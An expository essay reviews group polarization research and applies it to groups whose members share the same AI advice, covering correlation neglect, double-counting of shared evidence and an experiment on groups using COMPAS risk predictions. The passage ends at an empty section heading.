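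Baron and Roper (1976) used a task that leaves even less to argue about. In a dark room, a still point of light seems to move, and people estimate how far. Muzafer Sherif had used this illusion in the 1930s to show that people who hear each other's estimates converge on a middle value. Baron and Roper told participants that longer estimates were more socially desirable, and groups shifted towards them. Macmillan's *Group Decision Making*, a textbook chapter, attributes Sherif's different result to the lack of discussion in his groups. That can't be the whole explanation, because people in the exposure experiments shifted without discussing anything. A more likely reason is that Sherif's participants had no reason to think longer estimates were better.

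Burnstein and Vinokur suggested an explanation for the exposure experiments: someone who learns that three others would accept worse odds may wonder why and think of new arguments. In a 1975 experiment, they told participants how others had answered a dilemma, then had some write arguments about it and others write about a different dilemma. Only those who wrote about the original dilemma shifted.

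This is a good reply, but it makes the persuasive-arguments account hard to refute, since researchers can't observe silent arguments and could invoke them to explain almost any exposure effect. Sanders and Baron argued in 1977 that comparison motivates people to shift and arguments make shifting easier. In *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization*, published the same year, Burnstein and Vinokur maintained that arguments alone were enough to explain the shift.

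### What Isenberg's review settled

Daniel Isenberg pooled the results of these experiments in a 1986 meta-analysis. The average correlation between the experimental treatment and the size of the shift was about 0.44 in tests of social comparison and about 0.75 in tests of persuasive arguments. Squaring these correlations shows that the treatments accounted for about 19 per cent and 56 per cent of the variation in the shifts, respectively. Isenberg concluded that both processes contribute to polarization and that each can operate without the other.

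The figures are strong evidence that both processes exist, but weaker evidence that arguments matter more in ordinary discussions. An effect's size depends on the strength of the treatment, and hearing several new arguments may be a stronger treatment than glancing at three numbers. The two processes also usually occur together in a real meeting, because someone who argues for a position usually reveals that they hold it.

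Arguments seem to matter more than comparison when a question has a right answer, the group is trying to find it, and members answer privately. Comparison seems to matter more for questions of taste or value, when members want harmony and have to answer in public. A more recent discussion experiment by Mallinson and Hatemi, in *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change*, fits this pattern. On a charged political issue that was part of participants' identity, information changed some people's opinions, but getting it from other people in a discussion had more effect than the information itself.

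### Agreement and repetition

Hearing that others agree can make people's opinions more extreme, even on matters that leave little to argue about. *Social Corroboration and Opinion Extremity* (Baron et al., 1996) reports four experiments on this. In one, women at a college rated how attractive they found other people. Their ratings became more extreme after someone agreed with them and less extreme after someone disagreed. In another, dental patients gave more extreme ratings of how comfortable the dentist's chair was if another patient or the dentist had agreed with them. In a third, agreement increased participants' confidence in their opinions and the amount they gave to charity.

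The fourth experiment tested whether agreement makes people's ratings more extreme by making them more confident. Participants again rated attractiveness, this time after either a brief or a longer look. A statistical analysis supported this explanation. If so, inflated confidence could cause polarization as well as accompany it.

One result fits the confidence explanation less well. As Baron and colleagues had predicted, agreement and disagreement affected confidence more when people had looked only briefly. If confidence were the only link, the effect on the ratings should also have been larger after a brief look, but it was about the same. Agreement may therefore also make people more extreme in a way that doesn't depend on confidence.

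People may also become more extreme by repeating themselves. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) varied how often group members talked about an issue and heard others talk about it, and found that repeatedly expressing a view made it more extreme. The effect was stronger in groups whose members picked up and repeated each other's arguments. This resembles Heath and Gonzalez's finding that people become more confident by assembling reasons for a choice. The effect of repetition also means that a group can polarize after it runs out of new arguments, because members are still restating the old ones.

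### Moving towards the typical member

According to self-categorization theory, which social psychologists began applying to polarization in the 1980s, people who think of themselves as members of a group conform to the position that best represents it. That position can differ from the group's average because it also has to distinguish the group from outsiders.

Self-categorization theory measures how well a position represents a group by dividing its average distance from outsiders by its average distance from other members. Suppose a group has two members at +1 and two at +2, while outsiders are at 0. A member at +2 is 2 points from the outsiders and, on average, two thirds of a point from the other members, which gives a ratio of 3. A member at +1 has a ratio of only 1.5. The position at +2 therefore represents the group best, and if everyone conforms to it, the group's average rises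 from 1.5 to 2.

If the outsiders are at +3 instead, the ratios swap and the group should move down to +1. So the same four people can become bolder or more cautious depending on whom they compare themselves with. Hogg, Turner and Davidson tested this kind of prediction in 1990. They expected a group to become more cautious when faced with a riskier group, and riskier when faced with a more cautious one. Their reported results supported both predictions.

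Turner describes another experiment, by McGarty and colleagues (1992), in which participants listened to recorded arguments. Those who believed the speakers belonged to a group they were about to join moved further in the direction they already leaned, while those who believed the speakers belonged to a different group tended to move the other way. Arguments alone can't explain this difference, because the speaker's group plays no role in the persuasive-arguments account.

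But nobody has shown that people calculate anything like these ratios. Turner also finds the reasoning circular, because the most representative position starts at the group's average and becomes more extreme only after members' opinions have begun to shift. Something else must then start the shift. Perceived outsiders could do so, but most polarization experiments include no other group, so participants would have to imagine one.

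### Shifts that need no change of mind

Majority rule can shift a group's choice without any member changing their mind. Suppose five people would advise Mr A to move at odds of 3, 3, 3, 5 and 9 in 10. Their average is 4.6, but if the majority decides, the group's advice is 3. If their answers were 7, 7, 7, 5 and 1, the average would be 5.4 and the group's advice would be 7. Majority rule discards the views of the few who lean the other way, so the decision moves towards the side that most members favour.

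The majority rule here is a social decision scheme, a rule that turns members' initial preferences into a group decision. James Davis set out the general approach in 1973. Researchers list the preferences in each group, work out which decision each rule would produce, and see which rule best predicts the actual decisions. Under "risk wins", the group adopts the choice of its most daring member. For problems like the bat and ball, "truth wins" may fit better.

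Decision schemes explain group decisions better than they explain private opinions. Stoner's participants still leaned further towards risk when they answered again alone, and a voting rule can't produce that by itself. Decision schemes also don't explain why a group adopts one rule and not another. If "risk wins" describes a group well, that may be because its members admire boldness, in which case social comparison explains much of the shift.

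Lima de Miranda, Detlefsen and Schmidt (2025), in *Can gender diversity prevent risky choice shifts?*, tested several decision schemes with real money. They recruited 492 people in a university canteen in Kiel and formed 164 groups of three strangers. Each group had to agree on one of six lotteries, and each person also chose one privately. The safest paid €4 per person for certain. The fifth paid €8 or €2 on a coin toss, and the sixth, the riskiest, paid €9 or €1.

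Groups showed no general shift toward riskier or safer lotteries. On a scale that numbered the lotteries from 1 to 6, the average private choice was 3.48 and the average group choice was 3.58, a difference too small to be statistically significant. The median member's choice matched the group's choice more closely than any other rule tested. About 57 per cent of groups chose the median member's lottery, 24 per cent chose a riskier one and 18 per cent a safer one.

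Majority-male groups were an exception. They chose lotteries on average 0.29 steps riskier than their members' private choices, while majority-female groups chose lotteries 0.07 steps safer, which is indistinguishable from no shift. The difference remained after adjusting for members' private choices, so men's greater average taste for risk doesn't explain it. The researchers think men may take more risks in front of others, or male-dominated groups may have a norm that favours risk.

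The overall result may be weaker evidence against polarization than it looks. On average, participants started almost exactly at 3.5, the midpoint of the six lotteries, so they had no common lean for discussion to strengthen. Men started on the risky side, at 3.97, and male-dominated groups moved further toward risk. Women started on the safe side, at 3.02, but female-dominated groups barely moved. It is also unclear whether people see the middle of a list of lotteries as neutral.

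Earlier experiments with real money had conflicting results. Lima de Miranda and colleagues cite two that found groups taking more risk than individuals, three that found them taking less, and one that found no systematic difference. *Defaults, normative anchors, and the occurrence of risky and cautious shifts* (Jagau and Offerman, 2018) reports another paid experiment, which compared two explanations for such shifts. One was conformity, the wish to go along with the majority. The other was rank-dependent utility, a theory in which the weight people give to an outcome depends on how it ranks among the possible outcomes. The evidence clearly favoured conformity.

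### Can ordinary convergence look like polarization?

Group members' opinions almost always converge when they talk, and convergence alone can raise the average if some members change their opinions more than others. Turner and Smaldino propose that people with extreme opinions are more stubborn. In their computer model, opinions run from −1 to +1. The model pulls each person's opinion towards the others' and multiplies that pull by a factor that shrinks to zero as the person's own opinion approaches either end.

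If two people start at 0.2 and 0.8, the model's formula gives each a pull of 0.12 towards the other. The moderate moves by 80 per cent of that, to about 0.30, while the more extreme person moves by only 20 per cent, to about 0.78. Their average rises from 0.50 to about 0.54, although neither has offered an argument or tried to impress the other. Over many rounds and many people, this produces the typical polarization pattern.

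Turner and Smaldino acknowledge that the evidence for stubborn extremists is mixed and that the idea needs more direct testing. Van Swol (2009) found that having a member with an extreme view did not polarize a group further, which counts against the idea.

Some of the published shifts may never have happened. Most of the classic studies had people choose from a short list of numbers, such as −3 to +3. Someone whose opinion is too strong for the scale can only answer +3, and may still answer +3 after discussion draws them back towards the group. If a lukewarm member meanwhile moves from +1 to +2, the group's average answer can rise even though its members have only converged on their original average opinion.

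Turner shows how this could have happened in the study by Moscovici and Zavalloni. In one set of answers about de Gaulle, the reported average rose from 0.9 to 1.2. Turner assumes that the students' real average was 1.2 both before and after they talked, while the standard deviation of their opinions fell from 2.50 to 1.09. Converting those opinions into whole numbers from −3 to +3 gives the reported averages of 0.9 and 1.2.

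He applied the same test to ten influential studies from 1969 to 2010, including two by Burnstein and Vinokur and one of the main experiments on self-categorization. About nine in ten of the reported shifts could have arisen this way. His totals are 55 out of 60, though the rows of his table add up to 57 out of 64. Stoner's count of individual answers may have the same weakness, since some answers that appeared unchanged could have been hidden moves away from the extreme.

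Turner calls these shifts "plausibly false", meaning that the published averages can't rule out an artefact, not that nine in ten are wrong. His figure is a worst case, and finding out how many shifts are false would require the original answers, which he couldn't obtain. Explaining a shift as an artefact can also require strong assumptions. In the de Gaulle example, about 30 per cent of students would have to choose +3 before the discussion while about a quarter chose a negative number, which is a lot of disagreement for a group said to lean one way.

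Turner's model does not apply to studies that didn't use a short rating scale, such as those that measured blackjack bets, estimates of how far a light moved, or the damages mock jurors set in dollars. But those studies may have other statistical problems. For example, many polarization researchers treated people's answers as independent, although members of the same group influence each other. Turner still expects better-designed studies to find polarization in some situations, but the classic experiments are a poor guide to how large or common it is.

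### When groups become more moderate

Even if polarization is real, it doesn't happen in every group whose members lean the same way. *Opinion Network Modeling and Experiment* (2020) criticizes the argument and comparison accounts for predicting it in all such groups, however widely their members' opinions are spread. The three-member example suggests that this criticism is too broad for the argument account, where the outcome depends on which members know which arguments. But researchers seldom know which arguments people bring to a discussion, so they often can't predict which groups will shift.

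*Rhetorically-Induced Group Polarization in Small Opinion Networks* (2017) describes an online experiment in which like-minded groups became significantly riskier only if they were on one side of the issue. Shifts were larger when members disagreed more at the start, and when everyone could talk to everyone rather than only to their neighbours in a chain.

The proposed explanation for the one-sidedness is that groups may replace a hard question with an easier one. Suppose people are betting on whether the favourite in a football game will win by more than seven points. They may end up discussing whether it will win at all. Nearly everyone thinks it will, so the discussion makes those who bet on the favourite bolder, but not those who bet that the margin will be small.

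How much a group polarizes also depends on the setting. In two experiments on online discussion, Sia, Tan and Wei (2002) found that groups polarized more when members could not see each other. Their paper, *Group Polarization and Computer-Mediated Communication*, attributes this to members offering more new arguments and trying harder to outdo one another. Taylor and MacDonald (2002) had groups hold a more realistic online discussion over two weeks and found less polarization than expected. Established groups and groups discussing a familiar problem also seem to polarize less, perhaps because members have already heard each other's arguments.

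Including people from both sides seems to be the most reliable way to make a group more moderate. Vinokur and Burnstein tested this with 455 undergraduates in *Depolarization of attitudes in groups*, putting students with opposing views into the same discussions. They reasoned that if social comparison drives polarization, each side should become more extreme and the gap between them should grow, but if arguments drive it, each side should hear good points it had not considered and the gap should shrink. The gap shrank a great deal, and although the usual polarization also appeared, it was small by comparison.

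This result favours the persuasive-arguments account, although social comparison doesn't necessarily predict a growing gap. If students compared themselves with the whole group rather than just their own side, they would also have had a reason to move towards the middle.

Mäs and Flache (2013) observed both effects in the same people. Participants said which of two towns should get a new leisure centre. Those on one side received two arguments for town A and one for town B, and those on the other side the reverse. Everyone on the same side had the same counter-argument, much as in the three-member example. Participants then exchanged these ready-made arguments by computer with one partner at a time.

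For the first three rounds, participants exchanged arguments only with their own side, and both sides became more extreme. For the next four rounds, they exchanged arguments with the other side, and both averages moved back towards the middle. The persuasive-arguments account and Turner and Smaldino's model of stubborn extremists both predict this sequence, so the result can't show which explanation is right. Still, after three rounds of collecting reasons to favour their own town, participants remained open to reasons for the other one.

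## What should happen when every member has read the same AI advice?

Most explanations of group polarization assume that members learn from each other, either new arguments or where the others stand. Members who have all read the same AI advice have less to learn from each other. The classic experiments didn't involve AI, so applying these explanations to AI advice is an inference. There is more direct evidence on the related question of whether people notice when matching opinions all come from the same source.

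### Arguments that everyone has already read

On the persuasive-arguments account, the three people who each know two different arguments for a proposal and the same one against it move from +1 to +5 by talking. Suppose that before they talk, an AI recommends the proposal and lists the six arguments for it that they already know between them. Each person moves to +5 on reading the advice, and discussion adds nothing because nobody has a new argument to offer. A researcher who first asked for opinions after they read the advice would find no polarization, while one who had also asked beforehand would find a shift of 4 points.

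If the AI instead gives three arguments that nobody had thought of, each person moves to +4 after reading them and to +8 after the discussion. The discussion adds 4 points, the same as without AI, and that shift comes entirely from the members' own arguments. So shared advice doesn't necessarily stop a group from polarizing, but the AI's arguments should affect members before anyone speaks.

The prediction changes if each member asks an AI separately and gets three different arguments for the proposal. They again move to +4 after reading, but then move to +14 after telling each other what their AI wrote.

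| AI advice | Before reading | After reading | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1 | – | +5 |
| Same for all, six arguments the members already held between them | +1 | +5 | +5 |
| Same for all, three new arguments | +1 | +4 | +8 |
| Separate, three different new arguments each | +1 | +4 | +14 |

Discussion could also move a group away from the AI's recommendation. When everyone has read the same case for a proposal, members can add only what they know themselves, and some of that may count against it. Suppose three people each start with a single, different doubt, and the AI gives them all the same three arguments in favour. If each argument counts as +1 and each doubt as −1, each person is at +2 after reading the advice, and falls to 0 only if the others share their doubts.

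A group with nothing new to discuss might still shift because members repeat their views. Many AI systems also give no arguments. The groups of three, for example, saw only a prediction from COMPAS, so members had to think of their own reasons it might be right. If members think of different reasons, exchanging them should produce an ordinary shift.

### When following the AI is the norm

Members who have read the same advice still don't know what their colleagues think of it. The social-comparison account therefore predicts that their positions will shift when they compare them, even if no one has a new argument. The direction should depend on what the group admires. Officials who see themselves as quick to adopt new tools may each want to follow the AI a little more closely than their colleagues do, while doctors who pride themselves on independent judgment may each want to follow it a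 little less closely.

Trust in the AI might spread between teammates in the same way. Someone who finds a system useful but expects colleagues to disapprove may admit it only after somebody else has. But to show that trust spreads, a study would need to measure each member's private trust before and after they learn how much their teammates trust the system. It would also need a comparison group that uses the same system without learning this, because teammates who have watched an AI make the same mistakes may end up trusting it equally without influencing each other.

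Under self-categorization theory, group members should move away from outsiders, so the theory could predict a shift away from the AI's advice if members regard the AI as an outsider. If they regard it as a tool, the theory gives no clear reason for such a shift.

Majority rule can magnify the effect of the advice without any of these processes. If the advice raises the share of individuals who choose a wrong answer by 20 points, from 40 to 60 per cent, and they vote independently, the share of three-person groups whose majority chooses it rises by about 30 points. The magnification is greatest when individuals are closely divided. If the advice raises individual support from 80 to 90 per cent, the share of groups with a majority in favour rises only from about 90 to 97 per cent.

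### Counting the same advice three times

Suppose an AI is right in 80 per cent of cases, each of three members is right in 60 per cent when judging from their own knowledge alone, and all four err independently. The odds of being right are then 4 to 1 for the AI and 1.5 to 1 for each member. Because the judgments are independent, the combined odds that the AI is right are its own odds multiplied by 1.5 for each member whose judgment supports it and divided by 1.5 for each member whose judgment opposes it.

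If the private evidence of all three members goes against the AI, the correct odds in its favour are 4 ÷ (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5), or about 1.2, which is a 54 per cent chance that it is right. But before the meeting, each member can weigh the AI only against their own evidence, which gives odds of 4 ÷ 1.5, or about 2.7, a 73 per cent chance. So all three arrive in favour of the AI's answer, although each has a reason to doubt it. If they then treat their opinions as independent and multiply their three odds together, they count the AI's evidence three times and end up 95 per cent sure.

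The error is the same when the members' private evidence supports the AI, but it is harder to see. The correct odds are 4 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or 13.5, a probability of 93 per cent. Each member alone has odds of 6, and multiplying these gives 216, or 99.5 per cent. In every case, the group's odds are 16 times too high because they include the AI's odds of 4 three times instead of once.

| Members whose own evidence supports the AI | How often this happens | Correct confidence in the AI | Confidence if opinions are treated as independent |
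|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19% | 93% | 99.5% |
| 2 | 40% | 86% | 99.0% |
| 1 | 32% | 73% | 97.7% |
| 0 | 9% | 54% | 95.0% |

The group should follow the AI in all four cases, and it does so whether or not it makes the mistake, so its accuracy is 80 per cent. Before the discussion, the members' average confidence is also 80 per cent, so they are well calibrated. Afterwards, their average confidence is 98 per cent, an inflation of 18 points, although nobody has changed their answer.

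All three members of this group favour the AI whatever their own evidence was, so their agreement provides no evidence. Agreement was more informative in the pairs of men who judged contrast, because each man had looked for himself and might have disagreed.

In larger groups, the mistake can also change the decision. If five members all have private evidence against the AI, the correct probability that it is right is 35 per cent, so the group should reject its advice. But each member alone would still give the AI a 73 per cent chance of being right, and if the group treats those five opinions as independent, it will be 99 per cent sure that the AI is right.

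People in meetings don't multiply odds. If they averaged their opinions, three members with private evidence against the AI would stay at 73 per cent, which is too high but not nearly as bad as 95. Averaging would leave them underconfident when their evidence all supports the AI. The inflation is severe only if people treat agreement as extra evidence, and we can't work out from the arithmetic how often they do.

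### A model of credulous groups

*Extremism and Social Learning* (Glaeser and Sunstein, 2007) presents a general model of this mistake. The people who make it, called "Credulous Bayesians", update their beliefs by the rules of probability but treat what others tell them as less biased and more independent than it is.

The model starts with people who reason correctly. A group is estimating a quantity, such as the damages in a civil trial, on a scale where 0 is the best guess before any evidence. Each member receives a noisy signal. Someone with only one noisy signal should stay close to 0, and someone with more signals can move further away. If the initial guess is *k* times as precise as one signal, the best estimate from *n* independent signals is their sum divided by *k* + *n*.

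Glaeser and Sunstein give the example of three people with signals of 0, 1 and 2, where *k* is 4. Alone, they estimate 0, 0.2 and 0.4. Together, they estimate 3 ÷ 7, or about 0.43, which is more extreme than any of their individual estimates. They are right to move because each now has three times as much evidence, so polarization alone is not a sign of bad reasoning.

If everyone has read the same report, their signals share some of their noise. When *v* is the shared fraction of the noise variance, the correct divisor becomes *k* × (1 + (*n* − 1) × *v*) + *n*. If half the variance is shared, the three people should estimate 3 ÷ 11, or about 0.27. Fully credulous people ignore the overlap and still estimate 0.43.

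Glaeser and Sunstein prove that the more people underestimate the overlap, the more extreme their beliefs become, the larger their errors are, and the more they underestimate those errors. They also prove that adding members makes the group less accurate if people are credulous enough and enough of the noise is shared. An invented example with *k* = 1 and *v* = 0.8 shows how large the errors can get. The figures are average squared errors, so lower is better.

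| Group size | Error if members allow for the overlap | Actual error if they ignore it | Error they think they have |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.09 |

When every member has read the same AI advice, extra members bring so little independent information that even a group that reasons perfectly gains little from them. A credulous group gets worse as it grows, while believing it is getting much better.

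Glaeser and Sunstein's main evidence is an experiment in Colorado. Liberals in Boulder and conservatives in Colorado Springs separately discussed climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Both sides became more extreme, although most participants had little new to tell each other. This fits the model, but it doesn't show that anybody mistook their neighbours' opinions for independent evidence. Participants might have shifted just as far because they wanted to fit in, or because repeating their views made them more certain.

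The overlap should also be easier to notice with AI advice. People in Boulder have absorbed the same influences over many years and may not know where their opinions came from, but committee members usually know that everyone has read the same recommendation. Knowing this helps only if they adjust for the overlap.

### Do people adjust for a source they know is shared?

In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2013) tested this with a task that needs only simple arithmetic. Participants estimated how many items were in an imaginary container and earned more for accurate answers. Four computers each produced a noisy estimate. Participants saw computer A's estimate directly. They received the other three through intermediaries, each of which reported the average of A's estimate and one other computer's.

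In one round, the computers' estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0. Participants saw computer A's estimate of 12 directly, while the intermediaries averaged it with each of the others and reported 10.5, 11 and 6. Participants knew how the intermediaries worked and could recover the original estimates, which average 7.75. Someone who ignores the overlap and averages the four visible numbers gets 9.88, which is too close to 12. A control group received equivalent information without any overlap.

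Enke and Zimmermann scored each person's answers from 0, for fully adjusting for the overlap, to 1, for ignoring it completely. The median score was 0.68 with overlapping information and 0.05 without it. Tripling the stakes barely changed these scores, and people didn't improve over the ten rounds. Scores varied widely between people. In a model with two types of participant, about 17 per cent adjusted almost perfectly, while the other 83 per cent had an average score of 0.79.

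If the three committee members with private evidence against the AI neglected the overlap as much as the median participant did, they would end up 89 per cent sure of its advice instead of 54 per cent. This is only an illustration, because the experiment involved no discussion.

This error sometimes makes estimates more accurate. In the round with the 12, the true number was 10, so people who ignored the overlap came closer to it than those who reasoned correctly. Correlation neglect pulls estimates towards the shared source, whether that source is too high or too low. Across many rounds, it makes beliefs swing too far, but not consistently in one direction. A group that neglects correlation should therefore do well when a shared AI is right and unusually badly when it is wrong.

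Trading with other people didn't remove the error either. In an experimental market where participants traded assets using the same kind of information, Enke and Zimmermann found that prices were too high when the overlap made people too optimistic, and too low when it made them too pessimistic.

Most people can avoid the mistake under better conditions. In a simpler version of the estimation task, the median score fell to zero. *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019) reports that most participants had the skills to work out the right answer but approached the problem the wrong way when it was moderately complex. Drawing their attention to the correlation and the original signals had a large effect.

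A committee with one AI recommendation has a single obvious source to account for. Working out how much that source influenced each member is harder than in the laboratory, where the intermediaries always gave computer A half the weight. Colleagues seldom say how much of their opinion comes from the AI, and they may not know.

How strongly opinions overlap may matter too. Hossain and Okui (2019) found in *Belief Formation Under Signal Correlation* that people gave too much weight to moderately or strongly correlated signals but too little to weakly correlated ones. If the same holds for colleagues' opinions, double-counting should be a problem mainly in groups whose members rely heavily on the AI.

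### Four articles, one expert

Outside the laboratory, people hear opinions and reasons rather than numbers to average. In *Any consensus will do*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2018) had 240 people read invented news articles about Japan's economy. In the baseline condition, people read one optimistic article and one pessimistic one. In the other two conditions, they read one pessimistic article and four optimistic ones. The optimistic articles cited four different experts in one of these conditions and the same expert in the other.

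Compared with the baseline, four articles that each cited a different expert raised confidence in the optimistic view by 15 points on a 100-point scale. Four articles that all cited the same expert raised it by 13 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from 15. Afterwards, people could identify the cited experts at well above chance, so they hadn't just overlooked the names.

Perhaps readers assumed that the journalists had checked what the expert told them. The second experiment therefore used student essays on a Swedish tax proposal, since the students could hardly have checked anything. The result was the same, with an increase of 8 points in both conditions. In the journal version, *The Illusion of Consensus*, the effect appeared even when participants had just said that a consensus of independent sources was more believable.

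Some of this may not be an error. As Yousif and colleagues point out, readers may have thought the students all chose that source because it was the most persuasive. Readers could also have suspected that experts on the same economy rely on the same data, in which case four experts provide less evidence than they seem to.

A version of the first objection applies to groups with AI advice. Members don't choose the AI's recommendation, but they can reject it, so their endorsement may be evidence that it is right. Suppose that each member independently endorses right advice 90 per cent of the time and wrong advice only 50 per cent of the time. If an AI that is right in 80 per cent of cases gets three endorsements, the odds that it is right rise from 4 to 1 to about 23 to 1, and the group can justifiably be 96 per cent sure. The members in the earlier example would have endorsed the advice even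 if it had been wrong, so they could reach almost the same confidence only by mistake. Whether a confident, unanimous group is well calibrated or badly overconfident may therefore depend on how often its members catch the AI's errors.

Other experiments have found that people do discount a shared source. UNSW's *How can we get better at telling misinformation from reliable expert consensus?* (2022) describes research by Connor Desai, Xie and Hayes in which participants found several tweets supporting a claim more convincing if the tweets rested on independent sources than if they shared one, as long as it was clear how the sources were related. This held for tweets from news outlets and from individuals who endorsed opinion polls with emojis. But participants didn't discount the shared source completely.

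Differences in how obvious the dependence is may therefore explain the conflict with the news-article experiments, as Enke and Zimmermann's simpler task also suggests. The dependence is obvious when a member says "I agree with the AI", but not when a member repeats the AI's reasons as their own.

### Do groups catch the mistake?

Counting the same AI advice twice is a mistake that can be proved, like a wrong answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle, so one member who notices that everyone read the same advice might be able to correct the rest. *Too Good to be True* (Fehrler, Hochleitner and Janas, 2020) describes an experiment that compares individuals with groups on a puzzle that also has a provable answer.

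Participants guess whether a hidden urn is red or blue, with each equally likely. Each urn contains three balls of its own colour and two of the other. Normally, the experimenters draw three balls at random as signals, replacing each before the next draw. But for one of the two urns, say the red one, there is a 50 per cent chance that all three signals are blue instead.

Three blue signals then make red 71 per cent likely, because a red urn produces them 53.2 per cent of the time (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4³) and a blue urn only 21.6 per cent (0.6³). Two blue signals and one red make blue 75 per cent likely, because the misleading signals are always unanimous. People who ignore the correlation choose blue after three blue signals and are right only 29 per cent of the time.

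*Too Good to Be True* (*Management Science*, 2026) compared individuals with groups of three. Individuals saw all three signals and decided alone. In the groups, each member saw one signal, could tell the others its colour, and then voted. Performance was poor overall, and accuracy differed only slightly between groups and individuals. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, summarize the study as showing that groups and individuals both often treated correlated signals as independent.

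In 2024, Fehrler and colleagues added a condition that comes closer to a shared AI recommendation. All three members saw all three signals and could chat freely before voting. The researchers expected these groups to make fewer mistakes than individuals with the same information. The overall results differed only slightly, so there is little reason to rely on discussion as a safeguard, but also no sign that it makes the error much worse. The planned tests concerned votes rather than confidence.

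Correlation neglect can also affect votes when members have preferences of their own. In *Correlation neglect in voting decisions*, Moser and Wallmeier had group members vote for either a fixed payment or a lottery with the same expected value, after receiving signals about which option would bring the group a bonus or a penalty. The results suggest that some people switched their vote because they neglected the correlation between signals.

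A shared error can do more harm than separate errors even if people don't become any more trusting. In *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition* (Salahshour, Bhargava and colleagues, 2026), 600 people worked in groups of four. In each of 25 rounds, they estimated a room's temperature from a thermometer that they knew might be unreliable, though it was always right. From the second round, they also saw each other's previous estimates.

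In some groups, the researchers altered these estimates by up to 5 units, separately for each person. In others, they altered an estimate once and showed everybody the same wrong number. Groups that shared the same errors spent more rounds clustered tightly around a wrong temperature. Their members were responding to the same mistakes, so their errors didn't cancel out. They didn't follow each other more closely than people in the other groups did.

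Each member of a group of four sees three altered numbers per round. The group sees 12 different errors when the errors are separate but only four when they are common, so the error in the group's average has three times the variance with common errors. A mistake in a shared AI recommendation is a more extreme case, with one error for the whole group. But the altered numbers in this experiment looked like teammates' estimates, and people might treat a number from an AI differently.

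### What unanimity can hide

Members might hope to avoid making the same error by each consulting an AI separately. Sasahara and colleagues use theory and simulation, rather than human participants, to examine how well having several AI advisers protects against such errors. They start from Condorcet's jury theorem. If advisers are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes more reliable as the number of advisers grows.

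A person who receives the advice sees only whether the advisers agree, so they can't tell when a unanimous panel is wrong. This hardly matters with 14 independent advisers who are each right 70 per cent of the time, because all of them will be wrong only about once in 20 million questions. The simulated advisers were all wrong about once in 2,000 questions when their errors were moderately correlated, and once in 66 when the correlation was stronger.

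If all 14 advisers repeated a single answer, they would be unanimously wrong 30 per cent of the time. A group whose members all defer to the same AI is close to this extreme. A group whose members use different AI systems is somewhere between this extreme and full independence. Sasahara and colleagues cite a measurement in which leading models of similar accuracy disagreed on 16 to 38 per cent of multiple-choice questions. They also cite an audit in which nine models used as judges were worth only about two independent votes.

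Group members who ask different chatbots may gain more new arguments than new evidence. Three colleagues who consult three chatbots may each bring different reasons for the same answer, and the persuasive-arguments account predicts the largest shift in this situation. If the chatbots share most of their errors, the colleagues' agreement justifies only slightly more confidence than one chatbot's answer, and the variety of reasons makes the shared errors harder to notice.

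## Do groups follow a shared AI recommendation more than individuals, and are they surer of it?

In the experiment that tested this most directly, groups endorsed a shared AI recommendation more often than individuals did, but they weren't measurably surer of it. In a much smaller experiment, groups were less easily misled by wrong advice than individuals were. The way groups settle disagreements may explain most of the extra endorsement. The two experiments may also conflict less than they seem to.

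### Following a weak program more often

The experiment by Chiang and colleagues is early, and COMPAS is a weak AI by recent standards. It gives each defendant a risk score from 1 to 10, and the researchers counted a score of 5 or above as a prediction that the defendant would reoffend. Before the six cases that counted, participants practised on eight others and learned after each one whether the defendant had reoffended. COMPAS got five of the eight right, or 62.5 per cent, and the average participant got 63.1 per cent. Participants therefore had little reason to think that the program was more accurate than they were.

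In a pilot study, people who judged the main set of defendants without seeing COMPAS's predictions agreed with them in 42.3 per cent of cases. Individuals who saw the predictions agreed with them in 60 per cent of cases, and groups did so in 73 per cent.

Groups followed COMPAS more often than individuals did, whether its advice was right or wrong. They rejected right advice 24 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for individuals, but accepted wrong advice 68 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent. The benefit and the harm nearly cancelled out. Groups made the correct decision in 57.8 per cent of cases and individuals in 55.3 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. Someone who always followed COMPAS would have been correct in about 57 per cent of cases.

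COMPAS wrongly predicted reoffending much more often for Black defendants than for white ones, but groups' greater reliance on it didn't spread this racial bias. Individuals were 14 points less accurate on Black defendants than on white ones, compared with only about 2 points for groups.

### Surer only when they overruled it

Groups' average confidence was slightly higher than individuals' overall, but the difference was not statistically significant for either correct or incorrect decisions. This does not support the idea that discussion simply makes people surer of whatever the AI recommends, which would have made groups more confident than individuals when they endorsed its advice, even when the advice was wrong.

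Chiang and colleagues then split the decisions further, by whether people had followed COMPAS. Groups were significantly surer than individuals in only one of the four combinations, when they had correctly gone against COMPAS. Their confidence then averaged 4.09 out of 5, compared with 3.81 for individuals. People working alone were much less confident when they went against COMPAS than when they followed it, but groups showed no similar drop.

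The groups' extra confidence appeared when they had correctly rejected the AI's advice, which is hard to explain if groups simply talk themselves into trusting the AI. Chiang and colleagues suggest that groups' confidence may therefore be better calibrated than individuals' when they decide not to rely on the AI.

That conclusion seems a little generous. The confidence gap between groups and individuals was significant when they rightly overruled the AI and not significant when they wrongly overruled it, but that doesn't show that the two gaps differ from each other. Groups may just be surer than individuals whenever they overrule the AI, rightly or wrongly. A group can't reject the advice until every member has selected the other answer, so its members have support that someone deciding alone lacks.

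The experiment would probably also have missed a small rise in confidence on endorsed advice. Even the 0.28-point difference for right overrulings was only just significant, with an adjusted *p*-value of 0.047 against a threshold of 0.05.

Groups also don't seem to have followed COMPAS in order to have something to blame. At the end of the experiment, participants learned the true outcomes and divided the credit or blame for each decision on a pie chart. Group members didn't blame the AI significantly more than individuals did for wrong decisions, though they gave it more credit for correct ones (96 per cent of an equal share, against 89 per cent for individuals).

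### What the groups wrote to each other

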